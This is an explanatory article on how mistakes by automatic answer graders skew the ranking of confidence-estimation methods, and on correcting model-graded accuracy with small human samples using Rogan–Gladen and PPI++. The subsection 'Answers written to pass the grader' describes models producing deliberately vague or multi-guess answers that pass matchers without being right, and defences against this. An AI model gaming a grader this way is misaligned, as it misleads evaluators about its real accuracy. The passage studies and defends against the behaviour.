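Researchers often use a grader's verdicts as data for another comparison, so the grader's errors affect the conclusion. Ilia and Aziz studied this effect for methods that estimate a model's confidence in its answers. Four small language models answered 100 questions from TriviaQA and 200 from AmbigQA, which includes ambiguous questions. A person graded every answer, and so did a range of automatic graders, from exact match and BLEU to GPT-5.4 mini.

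Ilia and Aziz then ranked seven confidence methods by AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.5. They called a grader good if its F1 against the human labels was above 0.7 and bad if it was below 0.3. Averaging their results over all twelve combinations of model and question set gives these AUROCs for the methods that were best and worst by the human labels:

| | Human labels | Good graders | Bad graders |
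|---|---|---|---|
| Best method | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Worst method | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

With bad graders, the worst method looks better than the best one. Choosing the best and worst methods by the human labels exaggerates the effect somewhat, because with 100 answers per combination, some of the gap between them in those labels is due to chance. Even so, a researcher who relied on a bad grader could easily have recommended the wrong method.

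Simple arithmetic explains why good methods lose the most. Suppose a method accepts the answers it is confident in and rejects the others, and that a share *e* of these decisions is wrong. If the grader mislabels a share *f* of the answers at random, the method's apparent error rate is:

e(1 − f) + (1 − e)f

If the grader mislabels 10% of answers (f = 0.1), a method with a true error rate of 5% appears to be wrong 14% of the time, and a method with a true error rate of 30% appears to be wrong 34% of the time. The better method's rate rises more because nearly every wrong label makes one of its correct decisions look like a mistake. The poorer method is more often wrong about the same answers as the grader, and those errors are counted as correct decisions.

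The bad graders reversed the order of the methods, which requires errors that are related to confidence. The two categories in the paper's title are wrong answers that the grader accepts and correct answers that it rejects. When a grader rejects a correct answer, a method that had high confidence in the answer unfairly loses credit, and a method that had low confidence unfairly gains it. When a grader accepts a wrong answer, the high-confidence method gains credit and the low-confidence method loses it. The effect on the ranking therefore depends on which answers the grader gets wrong as well as how many.

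This is why a grader's F1 only roughly predicts how much damage its errors do. For answers by Llama 3.1 8B to TriviaQA questions, the three best graders were two language models and, surprisingly, ROUGE-L with a cutoff of only 0.1. Their F1 scores were similar, but ROUGE-L's errors seemed to do more harm to a method that prompts the model to state its confidence. Graders with an F1 of 0.8 to 0.9 still differed considerably in how well they reproduced the human ranking of methods.

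Ilia and Aziz recommend testing a grader by running the analysis it will be used for twice, once with human labels and once with the grader's. In their experiments, about 100 human-graded answers per combination were enough to tell good graders from bad ones. They call relying on another paper's validation a gamble, because the result may depend on the task, the models that wrote the answers and the methods being compared.

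### Answers written to pass the grader

Models may also learn to write answers that pass without being right, especially if developers train them on the grader's scores. *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (2026) tested answers that were deliberately vague or offered several possibilities. Matchers still rated them less correct than ordinary answers, and yes-or-no grading was harder to game than a continuous score. One defence against lists of guesses is Pan and colleagues' rule that an answer endorsing a wrong value gets no credit. Chandak and colleagues, who did not test for gaming, suggest also reporting multiple-choice accuracy. If a model does well only when a language model grades it, its results deserve a closer look.

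### Correcting a model-graded rate with human labels

A small set of human labels can correct a grader's average even if nobody can afford to label every answer. Suppose a matcher accepts 46% of 5,000 answers. People then grade another 200 randomly chosen answers by the same model, and the matcher grades those too:

| | Matcher accepts | Matcher rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **People accept** | 76 | 4 |
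| **People reject** | 24 | 96 |

The matcher accepts 76 of the 80 correct answers, or 95%, and 24 of the 120 wrong ones, or 20%. The correction for crowdworkers' votes, π = (r − F) / (S − F), applies here as well, with S = 0.95 and F = 0.20:

π = (0.46 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.347

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this formula for language models and traces it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) compares it with a newer method called PPI++, which starts from the human rate in the small sample and adjusts it:

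estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (matcher's rate on all the other answers − matcher's rate in the sample)

In the example, people accepted 40% of the sample. The matcher accepted 50% of the sample but only 46% of the other answers, so the sample was probably a little better than average, and the 40% should be lowered. The size of the correction is controlled by λ, which depends on how closely the matcher follows people's judgments. The value that minimises the expected error here is about 0.69, so the estimate is 0.40 + 0.69 × (0.46 − 0.50) = 0.372.

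| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher alone | 46.0% | 1.4 points |
| 200 human labels alone | 40.0% | 6.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 34.7% | 6.9 points |
| PPI++ | 37.2% | 4.7 points |

The matcher's own rate has the smallest margin of error, but that margin covers only sampling error, not the matcher's bias. The other three estimates are compatible with one another. PPI++ is the most precise of them because it uses both the human rate in the sample and the matcher's verdicts on the other 5,000 answers. With these numbers, the Rogan–Gladen correction is no more precise than using the 200 human labels alone. It would be far less precise with a grader that accepted 90% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones, because it would divide by the difference between those rates, 0.10, and so magnify sampling error tenfold.

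Rogan–Gladen lets researchers reuse S and F for other models, whereas PPI++ needs human labels for each one. But reuse fails, as it does with crowdworkers, if the grader is more lenient towards one model's answers. If the matcher accepted 35% of a second model's wrong answers instead of 20%, correcting with the old values would give an estimate of 52% when the true rate was 40%.

The peer-review study *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to a language model's classifications of 65,704 pairs of comments from different reviewers as similar or not. In a labelled sample, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly classified 3 of 94 other pairs as similar. Even this low rate of false positives matters when similar pairs are rare. For example, a reported rate of 5% would correct to about 2.2%. The labelled sample contained no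 pairs in which both reviewers were human, so the study had to assume the same error rates for those pairs, which it describes as plausible but untested.
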